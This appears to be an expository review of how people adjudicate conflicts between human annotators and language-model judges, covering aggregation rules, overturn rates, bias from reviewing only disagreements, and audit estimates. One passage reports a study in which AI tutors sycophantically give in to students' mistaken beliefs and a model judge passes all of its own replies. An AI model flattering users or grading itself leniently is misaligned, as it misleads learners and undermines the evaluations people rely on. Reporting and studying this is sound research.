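# Human adjudication of conflicts between annotators and model judges

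## Why human labels and model judges conflict

To measure how well a language model does a task, researchers need texts with known answers, and for most language tasks those answers come from people. For example, a person reads a news article and its summary and records whether the summary is faithful, or reads a comment and records whether it is offensive. Language models now do much of this labeling too, and their answers often contradict the human ones. In adjudication, people review these contradictions and decide what the answer should have been. Their decisions matter because models are scored against the resulting labels. If a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and a reviewer who trusts the model judge too readily adds its mistakes to the labels.

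An *annotator* is a person who labels texts in the first round. The *original label* is the label in the dataset after that round, and it often combines several annotators' judgements. A *model judge* is a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human rater. A *conflict* is a text on which the original label differs from at least one model judge's output, or on which the annotators disagree with each other. The *reference label* is the label against which researchers score a model. Unless someone adjudicates, the reference label is the original label, so every conflict between that label and a model counts as a model error.

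### How a dataset gets its labels

Much of the research on conflicts concerns factual consistency, meaning whether a text sticks to its source. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) defines a text as consistent if all the facts in it agree with its source, whether or not those facts are true. Human labels and model judges can conflict even on this question, which seems to have one right answer.

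Two collections of summaries come up often. The first, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), covers 100 news articles and the summaries that 16 systems wrote of them. Three experts and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on consistency and three other qualities. The experts then reviewed their scores that differed widely from the other experts' scores, which they could see. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Presumably the rise came partly from correcting mistakes and partly from conformity. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged the risk that scores would drift towards the average.

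The second collection is QAGS, from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020). Three crowd workers judged each summary. They saw it one sentence at a time beside the full article and answered yes or no for each sentence. The QAGS-C subset contains 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and agreement on it was 0.51.

SummEval and QAGS-C don't give each summary a single yes-or-no label, so Honovich and colleagues had to write a rule for each when they merged eleven datasets into a benchmark called TRUE. In TRUE's version of SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts scored it 5, and the crowd scores aren't used. In QAGS-C, the majority vote of three workers decides whether each sentence is consistent, and a single inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent.

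These rules can produce different labels from the same opinions. In a hypothetical example, three raters each score a three-sentence summary, giving it an overall 5 if they find no fault and a 4 if they find one.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Rater B | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Rater C | yes | no | yes | 4 |

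Under the SummEval rule, the 4 makes this summary inconsistent. Under the QAGS-C rule, the summary is consistent because sentence 2 passes by two votes to one and the other sentences pass unanimously. A model judge that objects to sentence 2 is therefore right under the SummEval rule but wrong under the QAGS-C rule. If rater A then objected to sentence 1 and rater B to sentence 3, all three raters would believe that the summary contains an error, but the QAGS-C label would still be "consistent" because every sentence would have at least two votes in its favour.

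The rule for combining annotators' votes can change the label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to label 400 texts from TRUE, with three workers per text. They combined the votes both by majority and by a strict rule that labels a text "inconsistent" if any worker does. On 39.5% of the texts, the vote was two to one for "consistent", so the two rules gave opposite labels. These workers agreed with each other barely more than chance would produce, and careful annotators would presumably split less often.

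(The rule is not the only thing that moves the labels. SummEval has the stricter rule and yet 81.6% of its summaries count as consistent, against 48.1% in QAGS-C. One likely reason is that all the QAGS-C summaries come from a single system, which was among the least consistent of those that SummEval's experts scored.)

### What a model judge does

A model judge receives the source, the text and an instruction, and outputs a label. Nahum and colleagues asked for a single character, 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent, and took the probability that the model assigned to it. They averaged these probabilities over two models and four wordings of the question to get a label and a measure of confidence. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, instead had two models write a reason and copy out the first unsupported words, or write "none". Any copied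 words made the summary inconsistent. This rule is also strict, and on QAGS-C its results are compared with human labels decided by majority vote.

In that study, the original label matched both models on about 83% of QAGS-C and 85% of SummEval. The two models matched each other more often, on 91% and 94%. A human label can still be right when two models agree against it, because the models can share a misreading. They also worked from the same prompt, which the annotators never saw.

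Whether a model judge conflicts with human labels also depends on which humans supplied them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all 1,600 SummEval summaries with one model judge and compared the scores separately with those of the expert and crowd panels. Across the four qualities, the model's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, and its correlation with the crowd workers ranged from 0.03 to 0.07. Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the crowd, so the crowd workers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did. Fabbri and colleagues had already noticed a possible problem. When a summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera", the experts gave it full marks for consistency and lowered its fluency score for the repetition, while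 the crowd marked down its consistency. Narayanan leaves the cause of the split open, and the two panels differed in procedure as well as expertise.

### Who is wrong?

Nahum and colleagues took 160 texts from each of four TRUE datasets. Two experts then relabeled every text for which the model judge's label differed from the original. In the table below, the last column is derived from the two before it.

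| Dataset | Texts in conflict | Original label wrong | Share of conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Conflicts were stronger evidence against the human label in some datasets than in others, and in three of the four datasets the experts kept the original label in most conflicts. The experts reviewed only conflicts, so any mistake that the annotators and the model shared stayed in the data.

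If reviewers are allowed to call a text ambiguous, a conflict can have a third outcome besides a wrong label or a model error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) ran four models on 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, and at least one model contradicted the human label on 40% of them. A filter then removed about half of these conflicts, keeping only those in which other models approved of the reasoning behind the verdict. People reviewed 344 of the filtered conflicts and found 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous cases. Because of the filter, model errors are surely more common among all the conflicts than 68 in 344.

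**Annotator mistakes** are the easiest to recognise. BEGIN consists of replies from dialogue systems, each paired with a passage that the reply should stick to. In one case the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the model judge of Nahum and colleagues gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts agreed with the model. BEGIN's labels came from a majority vote of three trained annotators, so training and voting do not prevent all such mistakes.

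**Model mistakes** were more common than label errors in PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing the tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing drums, and the second swaps their roles. A model judge can also give different answers when the same question is worded differently. Across the four wordings that Nahum and colleagues tried, Llama 3's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, was only 0.22, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. A conflict between Llama 3 and a human label may therefore disappear when the prompt is reworded.

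**Unclear or differing instructions** produce conflicts in which neither the annotator nor the model has misread anything. Wang and colleagues told their workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as not consistent. Atasoy and colleagues used the same data, but their prompt asks models only about information that the article does not support, so a garbled but accurate sentence can get opposite labels even when the worker and the model both follow their instructions. Other instructions do not say whether to use outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket, and a summary that says he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers will find the summary faithful only if they know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket and have not been told to ignore outside knowledge.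 Ding and colleagues created a separate category for claims that follow from the document only when combined with knowledge of the world. On average across the models whose summaries they examined, about 9% of sentences fell into it.

A sentence can have two defensible readings even when the instructions are complete. Another of Ding and colleagues' articles is about a chemical plant planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. An angry backlash in 2007 prompted the local government to move it elsewhere. According to the summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". If "in 2007" belongs to the protests, the article supports the sentence. If it belongs to the relocation, the article does not, because it never dates the move. English grammar allows both readings, and a stricter rule about evidence would not resolve the ambiguity. Ding and colleagues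 recorded both labels.

### Error and variation

The Clinton and Xiamen plant cases illustrate the difference between label error and label variation. A *label error* is a label that the rater would withdraw after reading the same instructions carefully. *Label variation* is a difference between labels that are all defensible under the instructions.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' judgements of their own reasons to separate labelling errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither, and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, with names removed, and said which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted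 their own reason. By this standard, 188 of the 500 items contained an error. After the errors were removed, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each. The items came from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed, so neither figure would hold for ordinary data.

Error and variation can be hard to tell apart. In one item, newspaper inserts cost as little as 5 or 6 cents in the first sentence and as much as $5 in the second. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, since some inserts can be cheap while others are expensive. Two of the other three annotators accepted the label anyway. The test counts it as an error because its annotator withdrew it. The test would count a mistake as variation if the annotator stood by it, which seems wrong to me when the annotator was careless, but it at least keeps the majority from outvoting an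 unusual reading.

### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the remaining variation. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes the traditional view that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, which aggregation removes. One practical argument for using a single label is that, as Honovich and colleagues point out, a developer who wants to filter out unfaithful text needs a yes-or-no answer.

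Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that differing labels can all be valid, and so prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that they cannot. Assuming a single correct answer is reasonable for "Does this image contain a bird?" but not for "Is this comment toxic?". On this view, a split vote carries information about the text and its readers that a majority label discards. Plank recommends that researchers publish each annotator's labels and compare a model's output with the full distribution of human answers. Plank accepts that annotators also make errors, and describes distinguishing errors from variation as an open problem.

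Later replies mostly address that problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats the observed differences as often combining error and legitimate variation. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, warn against assuming that every disagreement reflects different points of view. Their annotators labelled how two neighbouring sentences connect, for instance as cause or contrast, and they attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the task. A model trained to predict individual annotators' choices was right 84% of the time with 5 types of connection and 44% with 17. Their explanation is that people answer hard cases inconsistently, which leaves no stable viewpoint to learn. However, the other models also lost accuracy with 17 types, so the drop is weak evidence by itself.

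Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put both views into one notation. If a text has a single true label, the label that annotator *i* gives to text *j* on occasion *t* is

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here μ is the true label, β is error caused by the difficulty of the text, ρ is the annotator's consistent tendencies, and σ is temporary causes such as fatigue. This version treats ambiguity as part of β, so an annotator who takes the less favoured meaning of a sentence has made an error. In a second version, the true label may differ between annotators, so the same annotator may be right. Chew and colleagues offer a way to check which version better fits a given task.

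The choice makes no difference for the reply about Clinton, since both views lead to the same correction, but it determines whether a model judge that outputs "inconsistent" for the Xiamen sentence is wrong. The choice may also affect how much ambiguity reviewers find. Nahum and colleagues had experts discuss their differences in order to resolve them, and only a handful of texts remained unsettled. Seo and colleagues asked reviewers to point out anything debatable, and 46% of the conflicts were classed as ambiguous. The datasets and filters also differed, but some of the gap probably comes from the question the reviewers were asked.

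## Choosing which samples to adjudicate

Reviewing every label in a dataset would be the surest way to find the wrong ones, but careful review is slow and most labels are right. Researchers therefore use model judges to select texts for people to review. The selection rule limits which errors they can find and affects the reliability of the model scores they compute afterwards.

### Reviewing every disagreement

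The simplest rule is to review every conflict between a model and the original label and leave all other labels unchanged.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, applied this rule to fifteen older benchmarks on which the best models did so well that many researchers blamed the remaining mistakes on bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic problem said "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asked how many bags of cookies there were, but its official answer was 2 instead of 14. For most of the benchmarks, faults in the questions or answers accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures.

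Adding a model to the comparison can only lengthen the list of samples to adjudicate, and a weak model lengthens it mostly with its own mistakes. Atasoy and colleagues listed the summaries on which their two models and the original label did not all agree, with a cap of 100 per dataset. Conflicts beyond such a cap keep their original labels, as do texts without a conflict.

OpenAI used a narrower rule for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks graded by automatic tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Tests can also accept wrong solutions, but an audit of tasks that models often fail will probably miss this fault because it makes models appear to succeed.

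### Requiring a confident judge

Nahum and colleagues proposed a rule that sends fewer texts to reviewers. Their judge's two models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each answered all four wordings of the question, so its average covered eight probabilities that a text was consistent:

p = (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>8</sub>) / 8

If p is above 0.5, the judge's label is "consistent" and its confidence is p. Otherwise the label is "inconsistent" and the confidence is 1 − p. Suppose GPT-4 gives 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.95, and PaLM 2 gives 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.92. Their average, p, is 0.895, so the judge's label is "consistent". If the original label was "inconsistent", the two labels conflict, and reviewers receive the text if the confidence threshold is 0.85 but not if it is 0.95.

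For scores from 1 to 5, the judge's score is the one with the highest average probability. It conflicts with the annotators' score only if the two differ by more than one point, such as a 3 against a 5. If one-point differences had counted, over half of SummEval would have been in conflict.

Nahum and colleagues also had to review the conflicts on which the judge was unsure, to find out whether its confidence was a useful guide. Two of the researchers served as the experts who relabeled the conflicts among the 640 TRUE texts. They worked separately, took the texts in random order, and saw neither the original label nor the judge's. Discussing their differences afterwards raised their chance-corrected agreement from 0.49 to 0.85. Since the set contained only conflicts, they presumably knew that every text was contested, but not which side had given which label.

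The *overturn rate* is the share of adjudicated samples whose original label the adjudicators replace. The counts and overturn rates in the table below are calculated from the percentages that Nahum and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Conflicts among 160 texts | Original labels overturned | Overturn rate | Lower bound on errors in the full dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM | 63 (39.4%) | 27 (16.9%) | 43% | 11.6% |
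| BEGIN | 55 (34.4%) | 34 (21.2%) | 62% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | 28 (17.5%) | 13 (8.1%) | 46% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 36 (22.5%) | 10 (6.2%) | 28% | 3.0% |

Altogether, the experts overturned 84 of 182 labels, or 46%. The last column is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling only 160 texts from each dataset. The overturn rates are also rough. VitaminC's, for example, is based on 28 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%.

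The experts overturned original labels more often when the judge was more confident. When its confidence exceeded 0.95, they overturned more than two-thirds of the labels. At lower confidence, they often sided with the original label but still found some that were wrong.

Averaging explains part of this. If one of the eight answers favours the other label, it gives the winning label a probability below 0.5, so the average stays below 0.94 even if the other seven are certain. A confidence above 0.95 therefore means that both models gave the same label under all four wordings, which rules out any misreading that depends on one model or one wording.

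The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that a share *e* of the original labels is wrong, that the judge is right with probability *a*, and that the two make their mistakes independently. With two possible labels, a conflict arises when the label is wrong and the judge is right, or the other way round. The overturn rate should then be

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 10% of the original labels are wrong, the overturn rate is 31% for a judge that is right 80% of the time, 68% for one that is right 95% of the time, and 92% at 99%. A judge is usually more accurate on the texts where it is more confident, so conflicts on those texts are more often the annotator's error. Different rates of wrong labels may be one reason BEGIN and PAWS differ so much. By the same formula, with an 80% accurate judge, about half of the conflicts would be label errors in a dataset with 21% wrong labels, compared with a fifth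 in a dataset with 6%.

This only works if confidence tracks accuracy. When Nahum and colleagues repeated the analysis with single models, the overturn rate rose less steadily with Mistral's confidence than with Llama 3's. A threshold also leaves every error below it in the data, so it makes most sense when reviewers have time for only some of the conflicts.

### How the corrections changed the rankings

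Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models twice, once against the original labels and once against corrected labels. The corrected labels used the experts' decision for each conflict and the original label everywhere else. They ranked the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen consistent text a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Five of the nine models appear here.

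| Model | Rank | ROC AUC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 → 1 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| NLI model | 1 → 2 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| PaLM 2 | 6 → 3 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 4 → 4 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.83 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2 → 8 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.73 |

DeBERTa-v3 is a small model that Nahum and colleagues trained on other texts from the same four datasets, with uncorrected labels. The NLI model is a version of it that was first trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. DeBERTa-v3 lost only 0.04, but it fell six places, mainly because the large language models all gained and most passed it. Nahum and colleagues think it had learned the annotators' errors. Of the texts whose labels the experts changed, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36% consistent.

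GPT-4's rise to first place depends on the measure. By accuracy, the NLI model leads both before and after the corrections.

A more serious problem is that the experts reviewed only texts where the model judge (GPT-4 and PaLM 2) disagreed with the original label, so any change they made could only move the reference labels towards the judge and raise its score. The judge matched 458 of the 640 original labels (72%), and 542 (85%) after the experts changed 84 of them.

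Medical researchers have long known about this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, written for makers of medical tests, points out that settling the disagreements by coin flip would also improve a new test's apparent agreement. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, coin flips would have overturned about 91 of the 182 labels and raised the judge's score to 86%, slightly more than the experts' decisions did.

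The size of the gain is therefore no evidence that the judge was right. The link with confidence is much better evidence, because coin flips would overturn half of the labels at every level of confidence. Models that had no part in choosing the texts, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, also gained, but this is weaker evidence because language models often make the same mistakes.

### Errors that the annotator and the judge share

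A worked example in the FDA guidance shows how these unreviewed errors can inflate a score. A new test and an older, imperfect one examine 220 patients and disagree on 9. The new test is right in 8 of these 9 cases, so a researcher who corrects only the disagreements will count it as right about 219 of the 220 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about another 7 patients, so the new test is actually right about 212, or 96.4%.

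The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements. Researchers must also check at least some of the results that agree, using a method that gives the true answer. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also finds that the practice is typically not recommended, because its estimates are biased. Some medical researchers report the extra test's results without changing the original ones. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older method in the other 31, and the researchers left all 86 unchanged.

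People whose aim is to clean a dataset needn't go that far, because replacing a wrong label with a right one improves the data however they found the error. The bias appears when they use the cleaned labels to score the judge that chose the texts, or models that resemble it.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine models that all answered incorrectly on 51 of 1,000 items. If the models had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on fewer than one item on average. The reference labels exposed these shared mistakes. If annotators had misread the 51 items in the same way, all nine models would have agreed with the wrong labels.

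### Checking agreed samples

The remedy is to review both the conflicts and a random sample of the texts on which everyone agreed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this design for two model judges, with a control sample of items that both got right.

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether language models acting as tutors give in to a student who insists on a mistaken belief, for instance by saying that the class notes support it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the tutors and the judges. No human had labeled the replies beforehand, so a conflict was a disagreement between the two judges, which happened on 530 of 4,529 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 and found that the tutor had given in (been "sycophantic") in 520 of them.

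They also randomly sampled 100 replies on which the judges agreed. They could use 98 of these, all of which both judges had passed, and they overturned the verdict on 10. One reason may be that GPT-5.2 was a very lenient judge. It flagged none of its own 2,263 replies as sycophantic, so whenever Claude missed a sycophantic reply from GPT-5.2, both judges passed it.

Kasneci and Kasneci corrected those 10 labels but did not apply the error rate to the agreed replies they hadn't checked. Their published rate of sycophancy is 14.1%. The judges agreed on about 4,000 replies, nearly all of them passes, and if a tenth of those passes were wrong, the true rate would be about 23%. An audit of 98 replies gives only a rough estimate, but even the low end of its 95% interval would put the rate near 19%, and the high end near 29%.

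An audit needs to record how many labels the reviewers changed. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, two reviewers spot-checked cases on which two model annotators had agreed. The reviewers matched each other on over 95% of error positions, and the paper presents this as evidence that the models' labels were reliable. However, reviewers can agree with each other and still reject a model's label.

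### Estimating the total number of errors

With both kinds of review, researchers can estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong. The numbers in this example are invented. A dataset has 1,000 samples and two possible labels. A model judge contradicts 150 of the original labels, and adjudicators review all 150 and overturn 60% of them, which is 90. They also audit a random sample of the 850 agreed labels and find 2% wrong, which suggests 17 errors among the 850. The estimate is

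150 × 0.60 + 850 × 0.02 = 90 + 17 = 107

Counting only the conflicts would give 90 label errors and overstate the judge's accuracy. The judge scores 85% against the original labels and 94% after the 90 corrections. But it is also wrong on the 17 errors it shares with the annotators, so its true accuracy is about 92.3%.

The figure of 90 has no sampling error because the adjudicators saw every conflict, but the figure of 17 has sampling error that depends on the size of the audit. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for audits that each find 2% of labels wrong.

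| Agreed labels audited | Found wrong | Plausible error rate among agreed labels | Plausible total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% | 93 to 179 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 97 to 133 |
| 400 | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 99 to 123 |

An audit of 50 provides very little information, since one error more or less would change the estimate by 17. Standard formulas for sample size can mislead here. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) drew 293 records at random to check a model's labels, which gives a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. If 2% of labels were wrong, the margin would be about 1.6 points, but that is nearly as large as the error rate itself.

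Those researchers also reviewed all 35 records on which the model had low confidence, the opposite of what Nahum and colleagues recommend. Both choices make sense. Low confidence helps locate the model's likely errors when the model supplies the only label, while a model's confident disagreement with an existing human label helps locate likely human errors.

Auditors often take more samples from the groups where they expect errors, so they have to weight the results. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of 1,507 computer security tasks, in which a model checked twice whether each task's materials fitted together. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who couldn't see the model's labels checked 90 of these and changed the labels of 2, or 2.2%. Both came from a category of 149 tasks that the auditors had deliberately oversampled, drawing 25. The weighted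 error rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which is about 12 of the 1,400 tasks.

The largest category contained 1,134 tasks, and the reviewers found no errors among the 40 they checked. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 40 tasks this is 7.5%, or about 85 tasks in that category, far more than the 12 in the main estimate.

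In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy of labels on 12,726 product descriptions. Each description came with a claim about the product, such as its colour, and a program-generated label for whether the text supported the claim. A majority vote over 21 combinations of model and prompt contradicted 1,416 of the labels. One expert reviewed these conflicts and found that 946 of the original labels were wrong. Counting only these errors, 92.6% of the original labels were right.

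An audit of 400 agreed labels lowered the figure. The auditor overturned none of the 100 on which the models had been unanimous, and 12 of the 300 on which they had been split. Split votes made up 59.2% of the agreed cases, so the error rate among all agreed cases was 0.592 × 4.0%, or 2.37%. Agreed cases were 88.9% of the dataset, and 66.8% of the conflicts had been label errors, so the overall error rate was

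0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

The original labels were therefore about 90.5% accurate. The expert's corrections left only the first term, and Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the released labels are 97.9% accurate, with an interval from 96.7% to 99.0%.

That interval is probably too narrow. It assumes the unanimous cases contain no errors, but by the rule of three up to 3% of them could be wrong, which would add about 140 errors. The result also depends on the auditor. A second annotator, who relabeled the same 400 cases without seeing the first one's answers, disagreed with the models' majority on 5 of them, compared with 12 for the first. And the estimate for the released labels assumes that a single expert decided all 1,416 conflicts correctly.

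## How adjudicators reach a final label

When one expert decides every conflict, as in the study by Scarinci and colleagues, nobody can tell how many decisions a second expert would have disputed. Many studies therefore use at least two adjudicators, who first decide separately. When they differ, they can discuss the case, pass it to a third person, put it to a vote or leave it unresolved. The choice of procedure can determine whether a model's answer on an ambiguous text counts as right, but all four should give the same result for a clear mistake, such as the label on the reply about Clinton.

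### Discussion

*Reconciliation* is a discussion in which adjudicators who disagreed try to agree on one label. When the two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues discussed their differences, 69.3% of the changed labels went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a contradiction that the other had missed. Discussion works best in such cases, because an unsupported phrase is easy to overlook in a long text but easy to recognise once a colleague points it out.

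The same asymmetry could make adjudicators more likely to label ambiguous texts "inconsistent". An adjudicator who thinks the Xiamen sentence dates the relocation can point to a date that the article never gives, while one who thinks it dates the protests can only reply that the sentence doesn't have to be read the other way. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the few texts their experts never settled may be cases of real variation.

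### Discussion followed by a vote

Atasoy and colleagues added a vote for the cases that discussion didn't settle. At least one of their two model judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, contradicted the original label on 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two of the researchers, an AI engineer and a research assistant, adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C summaries and the first 100 of the 242 SummEval summaries. They came from different countries, which the team took to mean different cultural backgrounds.

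The two adjudicators worked separately at first. They could see the original label and both models' reasons, which may have influenced them, and they relied on their own understanding of what counts as unsupported. Like the models, they answered by copying out any unsupported words. They disagreed on 5 of the QAGS-C summaries and 17 of the SummEval ones, which they then discussed. If one adopted the other's view, that view became the final label. Otherwise, the final label was the majority among the original label, the two models' labels and the two adjudicators' labels. Two senior colleagues reviewed and approved the results.

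The published percentages convert to these counts:

| Who contradicted the original label | QAGS-C conflicts | Overturned | SummEval conflicts | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 12 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8 | 6 | 27 | 20 |
| Both models | 21 | 15 | 63 | 55 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 100 | 78 |

The overturn rate was 54% on QAGS-C and 78% on SummEval. Gemini looks far more reliable than GPT in the cases where each was alone in its judgment. The final label agreed with Gemini in about three-quarters of its cases, but with GPT in only 1 of 12 on QAGS-C and 3 of 10 on SummEval.

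Much of that gap comes from whether the models reported unsupported words. When a model contradicted the original label by reporting some, the final label agreed with the model in 16 of 17 cases on QAGS-C and 56 of 61 on SummEval. When a model contradicted the original label by reporting none, the final label agreed with it in only 6 of 24 cases on QAGS-C and 22 of 39 on SummEval. In most cases where GPT was the only model to contradict the original label, it reported no unsupported words, whereas Gemini usually reported some when it was the only one. The final label agreed with GPT all three times it alone reported unsupported words, and with Gemini in none of the four cases where it alone reported none.

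So the final labels lean towards "inconsistent" here, as they did in the discussions between Nahum and colleagues' experts. Annotators may overlook errors more often than they imagine them. The adjudicators may also have been swayed by the model's quotation, which they saw whenever a model objected. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the new QAGS-C labels did to the models' errors

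Adjudication can add errors to a model's count as well as remove them, because a model that matched an original label becomes wrong if adjudicators overturn that label. GPT began with 33 errors on the 235 QAGS-C summaries, 12 alone and 21 shared with Gemini. The final labels agreed with GPT on 16 of these, which left 17. But GPT had also matched six original labels that the adjudicators overturned in Gemini's favour, and these became new errors, for a total of 23. Gemini began with 29 errors. The final labels agreed with it on 21 of these, and it gained one new error, which left it with 9.

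GPT's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Gemini gained about twice as much, mainly because the adjudicators agreed with it in most cases where the two models differed.

### What the five-label vote does

With two possible labels, two adjudicators who still disagree cast one vote for each side and cancel out. The majority of the other three labels then decides. Since at least one model contradicts the original label in every conflict, there are only two possibilities:

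- If both models contradict the original label, they win by three votes to two.
- If only one model contradicts it, the original label and the other model win by three votes to two.

The result of every vote was therefore fixed before the adjudicators began, and they could affect the final label only by agreeing with each other. This also makes the discussion uneven. When two models oppose the original label, an adjudicator who sides with the models can get that result by refusing to change position, while one who defends the original label has to persuade the other adjudicator.

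The adjudicators agreed from the start on all but 5 QAGS-C cases and 17 SummEval cases, so at most those cases went to a vote. Even if every vote overturned the original label, both adjudicators supported overturning at least 17 of the 22 overturned QAGS-C labels and 61 of the 78 overturned SummEval labels. Voting therefore can't explain most of the overturned labels, but it may explain a noticeable share of them. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how often they used it.

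If the models were removed from the vote, the original label would win whenever the two adjudicators disagreed, so the vote still wouldn't be neutral. When two adjudicators disagree, their votes cancel out and the remaining votes decide the label, so a real tie-break needs another person who has read the text.

### Checking the SummEval estimates

Nobody reviewed the other 142 SummEval conflicts. Atasoy and colleagues assumed these would have turned out like the first 100. On that basis, they estimated that GPT's accuracy rose by 2.34 points to 91.00% and Gemini's by 3.80 points to 90.69%, but these estimates don't follow from their own counts.

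Among the 100 reviewed conflicts, GPT's errors fell from 73 to 35 and Gemini's from 90 to 18. That is 38 fewer errors per 100 conflicts for GPT and 72 fewer for Gemini. Conflicts made up 15.25% of the dataset, so the gains should be about

GPT: 0.38 × 15.25 = 5.8 points

Gemini: 0.72 × 15.25 = 11.0 points

A slightly better estimate accounts for how many of the 242 conflicts came from GPT alone, Gemini alone or both, which the original percentages imply were 34, 62 and 146. It gives gains of 5.8 points for GPT and 10.3 for Gemini. (The percentages also fit a total of 1,587 summaries rather than 1,600, so 13 may have dropped out.) Even if all 142 unreviewed summaries had kept their original labels, Gemini would have gained about 4.5 points, more than the published figure.

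Another check doesn't need the counts at all. When the two models agree with each other and with the final label, both are right. When they disagree with each other, exactly one of them is right. Their accuracies must therefore add up to

2 × (share on which both models match the final label) + (share on which the models differ)

For the adjudicated SummEval labels, the published shares are 92.37% and 6.05%, so the accuracies should add up to 190.8, but the published accuracies add up to 181.7. The sums are correct for the original SummEval labels and for QAGS-C both before and after adjudication, so the mistake seems limited to the extrapolated figures.

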